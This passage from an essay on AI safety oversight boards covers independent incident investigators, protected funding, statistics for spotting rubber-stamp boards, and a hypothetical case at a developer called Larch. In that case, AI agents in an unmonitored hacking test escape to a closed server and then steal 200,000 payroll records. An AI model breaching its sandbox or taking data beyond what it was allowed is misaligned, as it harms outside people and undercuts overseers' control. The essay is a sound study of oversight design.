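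Even if the board were blamed for only part of a failure, it could still be a scapegoat that protects one executive, especially if investigators rely on the company's version of events. The best remedy is to have separate investigators establish who knew what. Neither the developer nor the board should investigate a failure the board was supposed to prevent. In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions outside investigators should answer after an AI incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

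Investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to avoid offending it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of confidential information, they had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. A law could give investigators the right to enter a company's premises and copy its records, as American air-crash investigators can. That would cost public money and require people with rare skills, and it might make employees more guarded, since they would want a lawyer present.

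Another remedy, as Yoshino and Lemos suggest, is to make the company reply publicly to each of the board's recommendations. If the board asks for monitors on every cyber test and managers refuse, the refusal is on record before anything goes wrong. However, replies take time to write, and a company can agree "in principle" to everything. The rule works better if each reply must include a date by which the company will act, so that outsiders can check whether it did.

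### Finding allies

A board that criticises a developer is likely to annoy the people who fund it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Developers also choose their own evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

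However, AI overseers have more supporters than most police review boards. They include the researchers who signed the evaluators' letter, several state attorneys general, and the donors who helped METR secure about $71 million in commitments in six months. But they care more about a safety board's work than about the board itself. If the board stayed silent about a danger, they might well turn against it, as activists in Dallas turned against the police oversight board they had helped create.

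Yoshino and Lemos recommend protected funding and secure seats, which would make a board less dependent on such friends. Leaver's research on regulators also supports long terms. A developer could appoint members for a single six-year term, put six years of funding in a trust, and bar members from working for the company for two years afterwards.

These protections would make a bad board hard to replace, and a strong board can behave badly, as Oakland's police commission did. The rules should let someone other than the developer's management remove a member for specified reasons, such as missing most meetings, hiding a conflict of interest or approving tests without reading the file. Putting six years of funding in a trust would also be expensive for a small company, and the trust might run short if the number of dangerous models grew quickly.

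The Accord provides no fixed terms or protected funding. The committees it describes could become well known while remaining weak, which would make them more likely to be scapegoated.

### Would a protected board become a rubber stamp?

A board with secure jobs, secure funding and a modest official duty could approve everything with little effort, then defend itself with its paperwork if a disaster followed. This should concern anyone who worries about overseers making excuses. The second Boeing lawsuit shows that good records can protect directors in court even if the product was not safe.

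Penalizing a weak board for bad outcomes is an inefficient way to make it work harder, but a board with a veto should have more to explain when outcomes are bad. So the more power a board has, the more accountable it should be for outcomes. Every board should be fully accountable for how it uses the powers it has.

Outsiders can check the board's record for signs that it is a rubber stamp. Suppose one in ten proposals deserves to be refused, and a diligent board catches 80% of those, so it refuses 8% of all proposals. That board would still have a 43% chance of refusing none of its first ten, so ten straight approvals are weak evidence of a rubber stamp. The chance of no refusals in the first 40 is about 4%, so a record like that should make people suspicious.

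Even then there is an innocent explanation, because managers who fear a refusal may stop proposing dangerous tests. The record should therefore include the changes managers made before the board approved a proposal. A forum can also test a board directly, for example by having an assessor submit a proposal with a serious flaw, such as a sandbox with an open connection to the internet, to see whether anyone on the board objects. This would need careful supervision to ensure that nobody ran the flawed test. It would measure the board's diligence without waiting for a disaster, and give a board that expected such tests a reason to read every file.

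### One incident under two designs

A hypothetical developer called Larch has a safety committee with only what the Accord requires. The committee meets once a quarter, and Larch states on its website that the committee ensures safety problems get fixed. In March, Larch tests how well an unreleased model can hack, with the monitors off because they slow the test down. On the third day, the AI agents reach a server that should be closed to them. Engineers patch the server and restart the test.

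The committee's next report says that monitors cover 95% of internal use and that staff have identified one issue and fixed it. Both statements are true, and the committee has followed the Accord. In April the agents break into a payroll company and copy the records of 200,000 workers. Reporters quote Larch's website. The chief executive says Larch followed an independent process, and the committee cannot answer because its reports are confidential. Its chair resigns, Larch appoints a new one, and legislators lose interest in the managers who restarted the test. Larch continues to run such tests without monitors.

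The committee is a scapegoat, but it is not innocent. It could have asked about the other 5%.

Under a better design, Larch needs the committee's written permission to run a hacking test without monitors. The committee's two full-time staff ask why the monitors have to be off, and the committee refuses. Setting up the monitors delays the test by nine days. When the agents reach the closed server, an embedded assessor sees the alert and tells the committee the same afternoon. One member pauses the test.

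The committee asks whether the agents could use the same route to reach the internet. Larch's head of security writes back that they could not, and the committee lets the test resume. He is wrong, and the agents break into the payroll company. This time the monitors raise an alarm within an hour, and Larch stops the agents after they have copied 3,000 records.

Separate investigators then publish a timeline, which includes the committee's question and the answer it received. The head of security had never run the check he described, so he gets most of the blame. The investigators also criticise the committee for not asking the assessor to verify his answer, which would have taken a day. The committee publishes a new rule requiring such verification. If the timeline had shown that the committee approved switching off the monitors without reading the request, its members would have lost their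 seats, even if they argued that they had no control.
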